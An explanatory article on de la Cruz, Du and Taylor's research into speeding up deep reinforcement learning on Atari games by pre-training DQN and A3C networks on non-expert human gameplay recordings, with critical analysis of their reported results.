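# Pre-training deep reinforcement learning with human demonstrations: the work of Gabriel V. de la Cruz, Yunshu Du and Matthew E. Taylor

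## Learning Atari games from the screen, and a small set of human recordings

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error, guided only by a numerical reward. Deep reinforcement learning gives the agent a neural network so that it can learn from raw input, such as the pixels of a video game. Such agents have learned to play many Atari games well, but only after playing an enormous amount. Between 2017 and 2019, Gabriel V. de la Cruz, Yunshu Du and Matthew E. Taylor, then at Washington State University, tested whether recordings of an ordinary person playing a handful of games could reduce the amount of play needed. In their main method, pre-training, they trained the agent's network on the recordings before the agent played at all, teaching it to predict which action the person took on each screen. Reinforcement learning then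 started from that network instead of one filled with random numbers.

### From copying between games to recording a player

The work grew out of transfer learning, which reuses what a program learned on one task to speed up learning on another. Taylor and Peter Stone wrote a survey of the subject in 2009. In 2016 Du, de la Cruz, James Irwin and Taylor trained a network on one Atari game, such as Breakout, copied its weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) into a second network, and trained that one on another game, such as Pong. They chose the pair because the two games look alike. They also ran similar tests on Cart-Pole, a simple balancing task. Du's *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer* (2019) reports that copying more layers gave better results when the tasks were related. *How Transferable are the Representations Learned by Deep Q Agents?* (2020), by other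 researchers, was less encouraging. It reports that the benefits varied a great deal and that game A could help game B without B helping A.

Du gives this kind of uncertainty as the reason for using human demonstrations. A recording of someone playing the game the agent has to learn removes the need to find a similar game.

The first paper with human recordings was de la Cruz, Du and Taylor's *Pre-training Neural Networks with Human Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a preprint that they revised for a workshop in Stockholm in July 2018. It covers three games and two learning algorithms, the deep Q-network (DQN) and the asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C). Their second preprint, *Pre-training with Non-expert Human Demonstration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (December 2018), covers six games with new recordings and uses only A3C. *The Knowledge Engineering Review*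 published a journal version under the same title in July 2019. By then they had also written a workshop paper, *Jointly Pre-training with Supervised, Autoencoder, and Value Losses for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), in which the network learns to predict more than the player's action.

The project also led to two theses. De la Cruz's master's thesis, *Accelerate the learning speed of deep reinforcement learning by pre-training* (2019), covers the DQN and A3C experiments. Du's doctoral dissertation, *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), discusses the human recordings alongside transfer from another agent and from the agent's own past experience.

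### What the agent has to learn

In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, the player steers a character round a maze, eating dots and avoiding ghosts. At each step the agent receives a state, which here means the last four screens it saw, shrunk and converted to greyscale. A single screen would not show which way a ghost is moving. The agent picks an action, such as a joystick direction, then receives the next state and a reward, which is the change in the score. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or a probability for each action.

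The agent's aim is not the next reward but the return, the sum of all rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number slightly below 1, commonly 0.99 on Atari. With γ = 0.99, a cherry worth 100 points that the character will reach on the fifty-first step adds about 60 to the current return, while a dot reached on the next step adds its full 10. The value of a state, V(s), is the return the agent can expect from that state under a given policy. The action value, Q(s, a), is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in that state and then follows the policy.

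### How DQN learns

DQN learns action values. In the version that Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced at DeepMind, a network takes in the four screens and puts out one number for each available action, its estimate of Q. To play well, the agent takes the action with the highest number. To learn, it compares the estimate for the action it took with a target:

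y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward that followed, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between y and Q(s, a). Because the target includes an estimate of the next state's value, a reward's effect on the estimates spreads back one step at a time from the moment the points are scored. An older, frozen copy of the network supplies that estimate, so the target doesn't shift with every adjustment.

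DQN stores every step in a replay memory instead of learning from each one as it happens. In the 2013 version, this memory held the million most recent frames. Each update draws 32 stored steps at random, so one step can be used in many updates. The random draw also breaks up runs of nearly identical screens and guards against a feedback loop that Mnih and colleagues describe. If the network currently favours moving left, for example, fresh data come mostly from the left of the screen, and without replay the network would learn from those alone. Performance deteriorated severely without replay, according to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*.

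An agent that always took the action with the highest estimated value would not learn whether other actions were better, so DQN sometimes acts at random. In the 2013 version, the probability of a random action fell from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and then stayed at 0.1. The later version that de la Cruz, Du and Taylor used also begins with 50,000 frames of purely random play, just to put some initial experience in the replay memory.

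### How A3C learns

In *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016) removed the need for a replay memory. In A3C, several workers play separate copies of the game at once and send their updates to one shared network. At any moment the workers are in different parts of the game, so their combined data are varied enough without stored experience. The method ran on an ordinary multi-core processor, with no graphics card. De la Cruz, Du and Taylor used it for everything after their first paper because it needed little time and hardware.

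The network has two outputs on top of shared layers. The policy output (the actor) gives a probability for each action, and the value output (the critic) gives a single number, V(s). After a stretch of n steps, a worker calculates the advantage of the action it took at the start:

A = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV(s′) − V(s)

where s′ is the state at the end of the stretch. The advantage measures how much better things went than the critic predicted. If A is positive, the update makes that action more likely in that state, and if it is negative, less likely. The same stretch of play trains the critic, whose loss is the square of A. A small bonus for keeping the probabilities spread out discourages the policy from settling too early.

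A reward enters the calculation for all the steps that led up to it within the stretch, so it affects the estimates for earlier steps sooner than in one-step Q-learning. De la Cruz, Du and Taylor used 16 workers and stretches of up to 20 steps.

### Why it takes so long

Older reinforcement learning programs mostly used features that people had designed by hand, such as the positions of the ball and the two paddles in Pong. A deep agent starts with random weights and receives only pixels as input. It has to learn which patterns on the screen matter (feature learning) and how to act on them (policy learning), both from the same reward signal. Most steps bring no reward, and a reward may arrive long after the action that earned it, whereas an image classifier gets a correct label with every training image.

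De la Cruz, Du and Taylor saw that recordings of people playing could help here. Each screen in a recording is labelled with the action the person took, and a network that learns to predict those actions should pick up useful features. De la Cruz and colleagues described this as addressing "half" of the problem, but that is a loose figure. *How Transferable are the Representations Learned by Deep Q Agents?* found that the share of training spent learning a useful representation ranged from negligible to most of it, depending on the game, so the most that good features could save would also vary by game.

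De la Cruz and colleagues trained each A3C agent in their six-game study for 50 million steps. The agent repeats its action for four game frames at each step, so one run of one game comes to 200 million frames. At the console's 60 frames a second, that is about 926 hours, or more than five weeks of continuous play.

### Clipped rewards, and a way round them

Scores vary widely in scale across Atari games. A point in Pong is worth 1, while Ms. Pac-Man gives 10 for a dot and 100 for a cherry. Large rewards produce large errors and abrupt changes to the network's weights. DQN therefore clipped rewards, setting every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1. This allowed the same training settings to be used for all the games.

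Clipping prevents the agent from telling a large reward from a small one. Suppose the character in the earlier example can reach either the dot or the distant cherry, but not both. In real points, the cherry is the better choice, worth about 60 to the dot's 10. After clipping, the dot is worth 1 and the cherry 0.6, so the best policy takes the dot. In *Observe and Look Further*, Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018) give the example of a one-throw game of bowling, where clipping makes knocking down a single pin as good as a strike.

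Pohlen and colleagues left the rewards alone and compressed the value estimates instead, with the function

h(z) = sign(z)(√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01z

which grows roughly like a square root over the usual range of scores. It maps 10 to about 2.4 and 100 to about 10.0, where clipping maps both to 1. The learning target, which they call the transformed Bellman operator, becomes

y = h(r + γ · max h⁻¹(Q(s′, a′)))

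The network stores compressed values. To form a target, the algorithm expands the next estimate back to real points with the inverse function h⁻¹, adds the real reward, and compresses the total. Because it adds before compressing, ten dots eaten in quick succession are worth about as much as one cherry. Both total 100 points, which h compresses to 10.0. If h compressed each reward separately, the ten dots would add up to 24 and the agent would learn to overrate them.

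Pohlen and colleagues proved that this operator leaves the best policy unchanged in games without chance events. For games with chance events, their convergence proof covers only discount factors below about 0.02 with these constants, and they trained with 0.999. The support for using the operator in such games is therefore experimental. When they restored the standard target, training remained stable but scores were significantly worse.

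De la Cruz and colleagues were the first to build the operator into A3C. Their printed formula puts h inside the sum over steps, so read literally, it counts the critic's final estimate n times. This may only be a notation error, since the full-return version in their 2019 workshop paper does not have the problem. They compared A3C with and without the operator, using no pre-training, over four runs per game. Total reward over training rose by roughly a fifth in Asterix, 9% in Space Invaders and 7% in Name This Game. Ms. Pac-Man, the game that best motivates the change, gained only 3%, well within the spread between runs. Breakout hardly changed, although they count it among five games that improved.

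Performance in Pong fell by 24%. Pong's rewards are already −1, 0 and 1, so clipping doesn't change them, but h shrinks a value of 1 to about 0.42. The authors think this shrinking slowed the spread of reward information.

### The recordings

For both sets of recordings, the demonstrator received the rules and a list of keys, then played on a keyboard through OpenAI Gym, a toolkit for running such games. The game ran without the four-frame repeat so that it felt smooth, and the program saved every fourth frame to match an agent's input. Each saved entry records the screen, the action, the reward and whether the game had ended.

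For the 2017 paper, the demonstrator played five rounds of each game, each lasting at most five minutes. For the 2018 paper, each round could last up to 20 minutes, and the 2019 workshop paper reused these recordings for Pong and Ms. Pac-Man. The table compares the scores with those of the player whom Pohlen and colleagues recorded for Ape-X DQfD, their algorithm that learns from both an expert's play and its own.

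| Recordings | Game | Scores, worst to best | Ape-X DQfD player, worst to best | Stored screens | Rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | Pong | −10 to 5 | −12 to 0 | 11,265 | 5 |
| 2017 | Freeway | 28 to 31 | 30 to 32 | 10,241 | 5 |
| 2017 | Beamrider | 2,160 to 3,406 | 12,594 to 19,844 | 11,205 | 5 |
| 2018 | Asterix | 6,250 to 14,300 | 4,500 to 18,100 | 12,870 | 5 |
| 2018 | Breakout | 26 to 59 | 17 to 79 | 10,190 | 10 |
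| 2018 | Ms. Pac-Man | 4,020 to 18,241 | 31,781 to 55,021 | 14,504 | 8 |
| 2018 | Name This Game | 2,510 to 4,840 | 11,350 to 19,380 | 17,113 | 4 |
| 2018 | Pong | −13 to 5 | −12 to 0 | 21,674 | 6 |
| 2018 | Space Invaders | 545 to 1,840 | not recorded | 16,807 | 8 |

These datasets are tiny compared with a training run. In Ms. Pac-Man, there is about one recorded screen for every 3,400 steps the agent later plays. But they are not small compared with the expert recordings used in Ape-X DQfD, which contain 10,475 steps for Breakout and 21,896 for Ms. Pac-Man, and fewer steps than de la Cruz, Du and Taylor's recordings for Asterix and Pong. De la Cruz, Du and Taylor's data differs from the expert's mainly in the quality of the play.

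The authors call their demonstrator a non-expert. The label clearly fits in Ms. Pac-Man and Name This Game, where the demonstrator's best round scored far below the expert's worst. The gap is similar in Beamrider, but the five-minute limit explains part of it, because the expert's games lasted about four times as long. In Asterix and Breakout, the two players' score ranges overlap.

In Pong, the demonstrator's best score was 5 and the reference player's was 0. This reflects a weak reference player more than a strong demonstrator, because Pohlen and colleagues list 15 as the score of an average human. In Ms. Pac-Man, by contrast, the demonstrator's best score of 18,241 was a third of the reference player's best, but well over twice the 6,952 that Pohlen and colleagues list for an average human.

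## Pre-training a network to predict the player's action

De la Cruz and colleagues turned the recordings into an image-classification problem. The input is the last four screens, and the label is the action the player took. The classifier has the same hidden layers as DQN: three convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, and a fully connected layer, which combines the filters' results from the whole screen. A final output layer gives one score z for each available action, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

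p(a | s) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, −log p(a* | s), where a* is the player's action in state s. Pong has six actions, so an untrained network gives each a probability of about 1/6, for a loss of about 1.79. When the network gives the player's action a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11.

In the 2017 experiments, de la Cruz, Du and Taylor updated the network 150,000 times, each time on 32 recorded screens. This was the smallest number of updates that brought the training loss close to zero in all three games, and it meant that the network went over each screen more than 400 times. After that much repetition, a loss near zero shows that the network can reproduce the player's choices on those screens, but not that it could predict the choices on new ones. They could accept this because they wanted the features, not the predictions. They also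 treated every action as a correct label, although the player often lost.

They then copied the classifier's weights into the agent. The hidden layers serve the same purpose in both networks, but the classifier's outputs only rank the actions, while DQN's outputs estimate future reward. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the gaps between scores widen, so the scores can grow well beyond any realistic return. When they copied the output layer unchanged, its values tended to explode. They fixed this by recording the largest output during pre-training and dividing all the output layer's weights and biases by it. If the largest output was 40, for example, scores of 40 and 20 become 1 and 0.5. The ranking stays the same, so the agent initially gives the highest value to the action the classifier would have predicted.

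For DQN, they also loaded the recordings into the replay memory in place of the usual 50,000 frames of random play. Supervised pre-training with DQN therefore differs from ordinary DQN in both its starting weights and the initial contents of its replay memory.

### Replay pre-training

DQN can also learn from the recordings without a classifier. In replay pre-training, the researchers loaded the recordings into the replay memory and ran 150,000 ordinary Q-learning updates before the agent started playing. In principle, the agent can learn both features and a policy this way. The method can't be used with A3C, which has no replay memory.

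It has less to learn from, though, because rewards are much rarer than action labels. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, describe a second difficulty. The Q-learning target uses the highest estimate among all the actions in the next state, including actions the player never took there. No data support those estimates. If one is too high, the updates spread the error to earlier states. An agent restricted to recordings can't try the overrated action and discover that it is poor, as an agent that is playing could.

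### Results with DQN

In the revised version of the 2017 paper, de la Cruz and colleagues ran each DQN condition four times per game. Supervised pre-training raised the average reward in Pong, Freeway and Beamrider, but the difference was statistically significant only in Pong and Freeway. With only four runs, a test can miss a real effect, so the Beamrider result is inconclusive.

Replay pre-training on its own did little. It averaged 5,120 in Beamrider against 4,894 for ordinary DQN, a gain of under 5%, and in Pong and Freeway it did about as well as ordinary DQN or slightly worse. In the first version of the paper, a million replay updates in Pong worked better than 150,000, but still much worse than supervised pre-training. These agents also had the recordings in memory, so the memory alone can't account for the gains from supervised pre-training, most of which must have come from the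 copied weights.

De la Cruz and colleagues also ran supervised pre-training followed by replay pre-training. The combination beat ordinary DQN significantly in all three games. It also let them reduce the agent's random exploration. DQN normally starts with a probability of 1 of acting at random, so at first it makes no use of its pre-training and fills its memory with random play. They suspected that this was undoing some of the pre-training. When they started the probability at 0.1 instead, the combined method did as well as supervised pre-training alone, and better in Freeway. Starting with less random behaviour would matter most outside simulators, where a long period of it can be expensive or dangerous.

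Pettersson, Westphal and Riveiro later got mixed results in *Exploring demonstration pre-training with improved Deep Q-learning*. They started an improved DQN with human recordings in its memory and let the agent's own experience gradually replace them. In Car Racing, where nearly every good action earns a reward, the pre-trained agent scored 805, compared with 718 without pre-training. In Space Invaders it scored 345 compared with 670 after 10,000 episodes of training, and 495 compared with 545 after 20,000. They trained only one agent per condition and scored each Space Invaders agent on a single game, so chance could account for much of the difference. Their algorithm also makes just one update per recorded episode, which is far less pre-training than de la Cruz, Du and Taylor used.

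### Two checks in Pong

De la Cruz, Du and Taylor ran two further DQN experiments in Pong to find out where the benefit came from. In one, they pre-trained the network on recordings of random play instead of human play, and the agent learned more slowly than one with no pre-training at all. Random actions have no connection to what is on the screen, so a network can only fit them by memorising. The result shows that not all pre-training on Pong screens helps. It doesn't show how good the player has to be, because the experiment compared only human and random play. Random play also produces different screens from human play, with fewer long rallies, and this may have contributed to the slower learning.

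In the other experiment, they copied the hidden layers but not the output layer. As expected, the agent lost its early lead, since it no longer started with the player's preferences, but it took about as long to converge as the agent with the full copy. This is the best evidence in the 2017 paper that the speed-up came from features rather than imitation of the player, although it comes from only one game.

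### A3C, and a single round of play

The A3C agents in the 2017 paper had an LSTM, a recurrent layer that carries information from one step to the next, between their hidden layers and their outputs. The classifier had no such layer, so the researchers copied only its hidden layers. The agents therefore started with pre-trained features and an untrained policy.

Pre-training sped up learning in Pong and Beamrider, much more so in Pong. It made no difference in Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores only on reaching the far side. Ordinary A3C also does badly at Freeway, and de la Cruz and colleagues attribute this to poor exploration, which better features don't fix. The pre-trained DQN agent did improve in Freeway, but unlike the A3C agent, it had the copied output layer and a memory containing successful crossings, either of which might explain the difference.

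De la Cruz, Du and Taylor then tried a second kind of classifier with a separate output for each action, each predicting whether the player took that action, such as moving left. Each update trained one output chosen at random. Because they could follow the loss for each action separately, they kept training until all the losses were near zero, which took 450,000 updates in Pong and 650,000 in Beamrider. Results improved a great deal more in Pong and slightly in Beamrider. They presented this as a test of longer pre-training, but they had also changed the type of classifier, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes.

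They also tested the same classifier with less data, using only one round of play. The round lasted at most five minutes and provided 2,253 screens in Pong and 2,232 in Beamrider. Both games still showed a large improvement over ordinary A3C. In Beamrider, one round worked as well as all five.

### How far the weights moved

To see whether the agents kept the pre-trained features, de la Cruz and colleagues calculated the mean squared difference between the weights before and after reinforcement learning for each layer of each A3C network. The table gives their results in thousandths.

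| Layer | Pong, random start | Pong, pre-trained | Beamrider, random start | Beamrider, pre-trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First convolutional | 10.3 | 3.94 | 33.2 | 25.3 |
| Second convolutional | 8.02 | 0.80 | 8.50 | 4.35 |
| Third convolutional | 7.13 | 0.33 | 7.11 | 2.39 |
| Fully connected | 0.96 | 0.08 | 1.07 | 0.33 |

The pre-trained weights changed less than randomly initialized ones in every layer. The contrast is strongest in Pong, where the squared difference for the third convolutional layer is about a twentieth of that with random initialization. In Beamrider, the squared difference for the first layer is about three quarters as large. Pre-training also helped A3C more in Pong than in Beamrider. De la Cruz, Du and Taylor concluded that the classifier had learned features useful for reinforcement learning.

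The numbers are consistent with that, but they only show that reinforcement learning left the pre-trained weights closer to where they started. A layer can change little because its features are good or because the network hardly depends on it. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (*Are All Layers Created Equal?*, 2019) tested this dependence in image classifiers by resetting one layer at a time to its starting weights after training. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, resetting the first layer was very damaging, while resetting any other layer did almost no harm. The distance a layer had moved during training did not obviously predict the damage from resetting it.

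Pre-training also changes the overall scale of the weights, and a better scale can speed up learning even if the features are useless. In *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*, Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues (2022) separated the two effects by comparing networks with copied weights to networks with random weights drawn to match the copied ones' mean and variance in each layer. For skin images, a standard convolutional network scored 0.795 with copied weights, 0.635 with matched random weights and 0.664 with ordinary random weights, so the features themselves mattered. For a large set of chest X-rays, the three scores were 0.800, 0.794 and 0.796, so copying the weights gave hardly any gain. De la Cruz, Du and Taylor did not run this control. In their closest experiment, they pre-trained the network on random play, and the resulting weights did not help.

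### Six games with A3C

For the 2018 paper, de la Cruz and colleagues dropped the LSTM layer, so they could copy the policy output as well as the hidden layers. Only the value output started from random weights. They again divided the policy output by its largest recorded value. In A3C, this makes the agent try other actions more often while still favouring the player's choices. For example, if one of six actions scores 10 and the rest score 0, the first has a probability of almost 1, but after dividing by 10 it has a probability of only about 0.35.

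They increased pre-training to 750,000 updates and tried to correct an imbalance in the recordings. In Breakout, for example, the player mostly did nothing while waiting for the ball to come back, so a classifier could be right most of the time by always predicting no action. The authors therefore sampled by action, with the aim of giving each batch a fairly even mix. (They describe sampling actions in proportion to their share of the recordings, which, taken literally, would preserve the imbalance.)

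They trained four agents per condition and tested them after every million steps. Their main measure, total reward, is the area under the learning curve:

total reward ≈ Σₜ (f(t − 1) + f(t)) / 2

where f(t) is the average test score after t million steps. An agent that improves early gets a larger total than one that reaches the same final score late. Dividing by 50, the number of millions of steps, gives the average score over the whole of training. In Ms. Pac-Man, this was about 1,570 for plain A3C.

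With plain A3C, the effect of pre-training ranged from −18.01% in Asterix to +32.56% in Ms. Pac-Man. The paper's headline result is larger, +67.36% in Ms. Pac-Man, but that agent also used the transformed Bellman operator, and de la Cruz, Du and Taylor compared it with an agent that had neither change. A fair test of pre-training compares two agents that both use the operator. The paper gives the total rewards for both but not the percentage difference. In Ms. Pac-Man, the total reward was 131,239 with pre-training and 80,960 without, a gain of 62%. The last column of the table gives the same calculation for every game, and the percentages in the other two columns come from the paper.

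| Game | Pre-training, no operator | Pre-training and operator, against neither | Pre-training, operator in both agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asterix | −18% | +15% | −3% |
| Breakout | +11% | +8% | +8% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | +33% | +67% | +62% |
| Name This Game | +1% | +16% | +8% |
| Pong | +20% | +18% | +55% |
| Space Invaders | +15% | +21% | +11% |

The Ms. Pac-Man result is robust, with a gain about five times the larger of the two standard deviations between runs. The operator adds only 3% without pre-training but 26% with it, so the two seem to reinforce each other in this game. De la Cruz and colleagues suggest that this is because people chase the ghosts when they become edible, since a ghost is worth far more than a dot, but clipped rewards give the agent little reason to keep that habit.

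The 55% gain in Pong is less impressive than it looks because the operator slowed learning in that game. Pre-training made up for the slowdown, bringing the agent back to about the level of the pre-trained agent without the operator. The 20% gain with plain A3C is a better measure of how much pre-training can help in Pong.

In Asterix, the operator produced all of the 15% gain. The 3% loss from pre-training is tiny compared with the variation between runs, and the pre-trained agents finished with a higher average score, 8,566 against 7,346. The 18% loss with plain A3C is harder to dismiss, although those runs also varied a lot, and de la Cruz, Du and Taylor don't explain it. The gains in Breakout and Name This Game are small but fairly easy to distinguish from the variation between runs. The gain in Space Invaders is less certain.

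The player's skill doesn't account for this pattern. In Ms. Pac-Man, the best average score of any agent, 3,539, was below the demonstrator's worst round of 4,020, so the agents had plenty to learn from the recordings. But pre-training didn't help in Asterix, where the demonstrator was also strong compared with plain A3C. In Breakout, pre-training still helped a little, although the agents averaged over 400 points and the demonstrator never scored above 59.

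De la Cruz, Du and Taylor also measure the Ms. Pac-Man gain in training time. Plain A3C reached its highest average score, 2,052, after 49 million steps, and the agent with both pre-training and the operator passed that score after 11 million. Again, the gain attributed to pre-training includes whatever the operator contributed. An agent with the operator alone also passed 2,052, since its best score was 2,172, but the paper doesn't report when. The 49 million figure is also unreliable because it marks the highest of about 50 noisy test results, and plain A3C may have come close to that score much earlier. The 11 million steps don't include the 750,000 pre-training updates, which took computing time but no play.

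### How much of the network to copy

Finally, de la Cruz and colleagues compared copying the whole network with copying only part of it: all but the output layer, the three convolutional layers, the first two, or just the first. They kept the operator switched on in every test.

In Pong, copying each extra layer helped. In Breakout and Space Invaders, the number of layers copied made no obvious difference. Copying only the first layer was the worst option in Ms. Pac-Man and the best in Name This Game, though every option in both games beat plain A3C. In Asterix, copying everything worked best, and partial copies did about as well as plain A3C. Since the operator alone had beaten plain A3C in Asterix, a partial copy may have been worse than no copy.

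The authors recommend copying the whole network, which was the best or nearly the best option in most games. They reason that early layers learn general features and later layers learn task-specific ones, which are worth keeping when the agent will play the same game. But a full copy also includes the player's policy, so its results don't isolate the features' contribution. Copying everything except the output layer tests that contribution more cleanly, and it was competitive in four of the six games.

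## Adding value and autoencoder losses

Copying the whole classifier into A3C still left the critic with random weights, because the classifier predicts only actions. De la Cruz, Du and Taylor also suspected that a network trained only to copy a player's actions would learn features tied too closely to those actions, some of which were mistakes. In their 2019 workshop paper, they tried to fix these problems by also training the network on the same recordings to predict the return the player went on to earn and to reconstruct the screen.

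### Which parts of the screen mattered

The concern about features came from heatmaps in the six-game paper. De la Cruz and colleagues made them with a modified version of Grad-CAM, a method for showing which regions of an image raise a network's score for a particular output. It uses the last convolutional layer, which produces a stack of feature maps. Each map is a coarse grid showing how strongly one filter responds at each place on the screen. For an action a, map k gets the weight

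α_k = average over all positions (i, j) of ∂y_a / ∂M_k(i, j)

where y_a is the network's score for the action before the softmax and M_k(i, j) is the filter's response at one position. The weight is positive if a stronger response would raise the score. Standard Grad-CAM adds up the weighted maps and then sets negative totals to zero. De la Cruz and colleagues couldn't interpret the results for A3C, so they set negative weights to zero before adding:

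standard: max(0, Σ_k α_k M_k)

modified: Σ_k max(0, α_k) M_k

A bright region in the modified heatmap contains something that raises the action's score, even if the region as a whole lowers it. Suppose two filters both respond with strength 1 at the same spot, and their weights are 0.5 and −0.8. Their combined contribution is −0.3, so the standard heatmap shows 0 there, but the modified one shows 0.5.

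De la Cruz, Du and Taylor saved the screens from one game played by a fully trained agent that had started from pre-trained weights, then fed them to three networks. With random weights, most of the screen was bright. With the pre-trained classifier, the brightest regions were the paddles, both of them in Pong and the single one in Breakout. With the fully trained agent, the bright region mainly followed the ball, most clearly in Pong. The areas around the paddles were still faintly lit.

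De la Cruz and colleagues explain the classifier's heatmaps by noting that the player's key presses move the paddle. That explains the player's own paddle but not the opponent's, which the player doesn't control. They also attribute the faint paddles in the trained agent's heatmaps to pre-training. To show this, they would have needed heatmaps from an agent trained without pre-training, since any good Pong agent has to account for where its paddle is.

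They didn't test the heatmaps by changing the screens either, for example by erasing the ball and checking whether the network chose a different action. The heatmaps suggest that the classifier and the trained agent relied on different parts of the screen, but they don't establish that the classifier ignored the ball or that its features held the agent back. In fact, pre-training on actions alone had raised total reward in Pong by 20%.

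### Self-imitation learning

The 2019 paper also added self-imitation learning, which changed how the agent learns once it starts playing. *Self-Imitation Learning* (Oh, Guo and colleagues, 2018) introduced this method to make an agent repeat its past successes. Its main example is Montezuma's Revenge, where the character has to pick up a key before it can open a door. An ordinary actor-critic agent sometimes picked up the key by chance but didn't learn to do so consistently, so it rarely got the chance to learn about the door.

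With self-imitation, the agent keeps a replay memory of states, actions and returns. Each return G comes from the rewards that actually followed, so the agent calculates it once the game ends. Training draws steps from this memory and minimises two losses:

policy loss = −log π(a | s) · (G − V(s))₊

value loss = ½ ((G − V(s))₊)²

Here π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives to the stored action, and (x)₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The policy loss is the classifier's cross-entropy loss, with the agent's own past action as the label, multiplied by how much the return exceeded the critic's estimate.

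Suppose the critic's estimate for a state is 3 and the policy gives the stored action a probability of 0.25. If the return was 5, the weight is 5 − 3 = 2, the policy loss is 2 × −ln(0.25) ≈ 2.77, and the value loss is 2. Training makes the action more likely and moves the estimate up towards 5. If the return was 1, both losses are zero, so nothing changes. Ordinary A3C would instead use an advantage of −2, making the action less likely and lowering the estimate.

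Self-imitation ignores the shortfall because, in a game without chance events, a return is only a lower bound on what the best policy could achieve from that state and action. A return of 5 proves that the agent can get at least 5, so an estimate of 3 is too low. A return of 1 doesn't prove that the estimate is too high, because the action may have been good and the agent may have blundered ten steps later. Oh and colleagues derived the losses from this lower bound. The argument is weaker in games with chance events, where a high return may be luck, but the ordinary actor-critic updates continue alongside self-imitation and can bring an inflated estimate back down.

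Oh and colleagues found that self-imitation raised the median score across 49 Atari games from 96% to 139% of human level. In Ms. Pac-Man, the score rose from 2,843 to 4,025. In a few games, the agent learned quickly at first but then got stuck repeating a mediocre policy.

De la Cruz and colleagues added self-imitation to A3C as a seventeenth worker. It plays no game of its own and learns only from a shared memory that the other 16 workers fill. To keep using raw scores, they compressed the stored returns with the function h from the transformed Bellman operator, working backwards from the end of each game:

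G_t = h(r_{t+1} + γ · h⁻¹(G_{t+1}))

Without any human recordings, A3C with both the operator and self-imitation did better than plain A3C or A3C with either addition alone. The improvement was large in Ms. Pac-Man. De la Cruz and colleagues used this stronger agent for all their pre-training experiments.

### Three losses on one network

In joint pre-training, the three convolutional layers and the fully connected layer feed three outputs: a probability for each action, a value estimate, and a reconstruction of the input image. The network minimises the sum of three losses:

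L = −log p(a* | s) · (G − V(s))₊ + ½ (G − V(s))² + reconstruction error

Here a* is the player's action and G is the return the player went on to earn. Because the recordings contain complete sequences of rewards, the researchers could calculate G directly instead of relying on the critic's own estimate of later states, as A3C does. (The joint equation in the paper gives the input image as the value target, but this must be a misprint. The authors' description makes the return the target, and so do Du, Warnell and colleagues (2020), in *Lucid Dreaming for Experience Replay*, which reuses the method.)

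The action loss uses the weight from self-imitation learning. The value loss leaves out the restriction to positive differences, so the critic learns from the player's bad stretches as well as the good ones. Its estimate should therefore settle near the player's average return from similar screens, and the action loss then trains the network to copy only the moves after which the player did better than that. If a ghost catches Ms. Pac-Man shortly after a turn, the return is probably below average and the network doesn't learn to make that turn. The filter is crude because it also discards good moves that the player followed with mistakes, and keeps poor moves that happened to turn out well.

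The weighting could make the action loss disappear even if the network hasn't learned the actions. Most recorded screens appear only once, each with a single return, so a network with enough capacity could memorise the returns, and G − V would then be close to zero everywhere. De la Cruz and colleagues ran 50,000 updates of 32 screens each, a fifteenth of the number in the six-game study but still about 110 passes through the Ms. Pac-Man recordings. They don't report how closely the network fitted the returns.

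The third output makes the network an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a smaller set of numbers and then rebuilds it. To rebuild a screen accurately, the network has to keep information about everything visible, including things that didn't affect the player's next move. De la Cruz and colleagues took the idea from Lei Le, Andrew Patterson and Martha White's supervised autoencoders, which combine reconstruction with classification. They hoped the combination would preserve the features learned from action prediction and add more general ones. But reconstruction can still miss important features. The ball in Pong covers only a few pixels, so if the loss averages errors over the whole screen, leaving out the ball barely increases the loss.

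After pre-training, the researchers copied the shared layers and the action and value outputs into the agent. They then dropped all three pre-training losses, and the agent learned only through A3C and self-imitation. This is a major difference from DQfD, the method from *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, which keeps training on its recorded demonstrations during play.

De la Cruz, Du and Taylor give two reasons for combining pre-training with self-imitation. An agent that starts with a reasonable policy should produce some good games early, which self-imitation can then reinforce, and the human recordings "can be loaded" into the self-imitation memory. However, their pseudocode starts with an empty memory, and they don't describe loading the recordings in any experiment, so the reported gains seem to come from the copied weights alone.

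### Results in two games

De la Cruz and colleagues tested the method only in Ms. Pac-Man and Pong, with three runs per condition. They compared joint pre-training with two simpler versions.

| Pre-training | Weight on the player's actions | Result in Ms. Pac-Man | Result in Pong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actions only | Equal | Slightly above the baseline | Above the baseline, fastest to learn |
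| Actions and value | (G − V)₊ | About 8,000 | Above the baseline |
| Actions, value and reconstruction | (G − V)₊ | About 8,000 | Above the baseline |

Pre-training added about 3,000 points, or 60%, to the Ms. Pac-Man score, compared with the 4,975 that Du and colleagues later measured for the same algorithm without pre-training. The estimate is rough because they used the best saved network from each of eight runs, tested their agents differently and had a smaller replay memory. The score is also more than double the 3,539 that the best agent in the six-game study reached, but this is a less useful comparison because that agent didn't use self-imitation.

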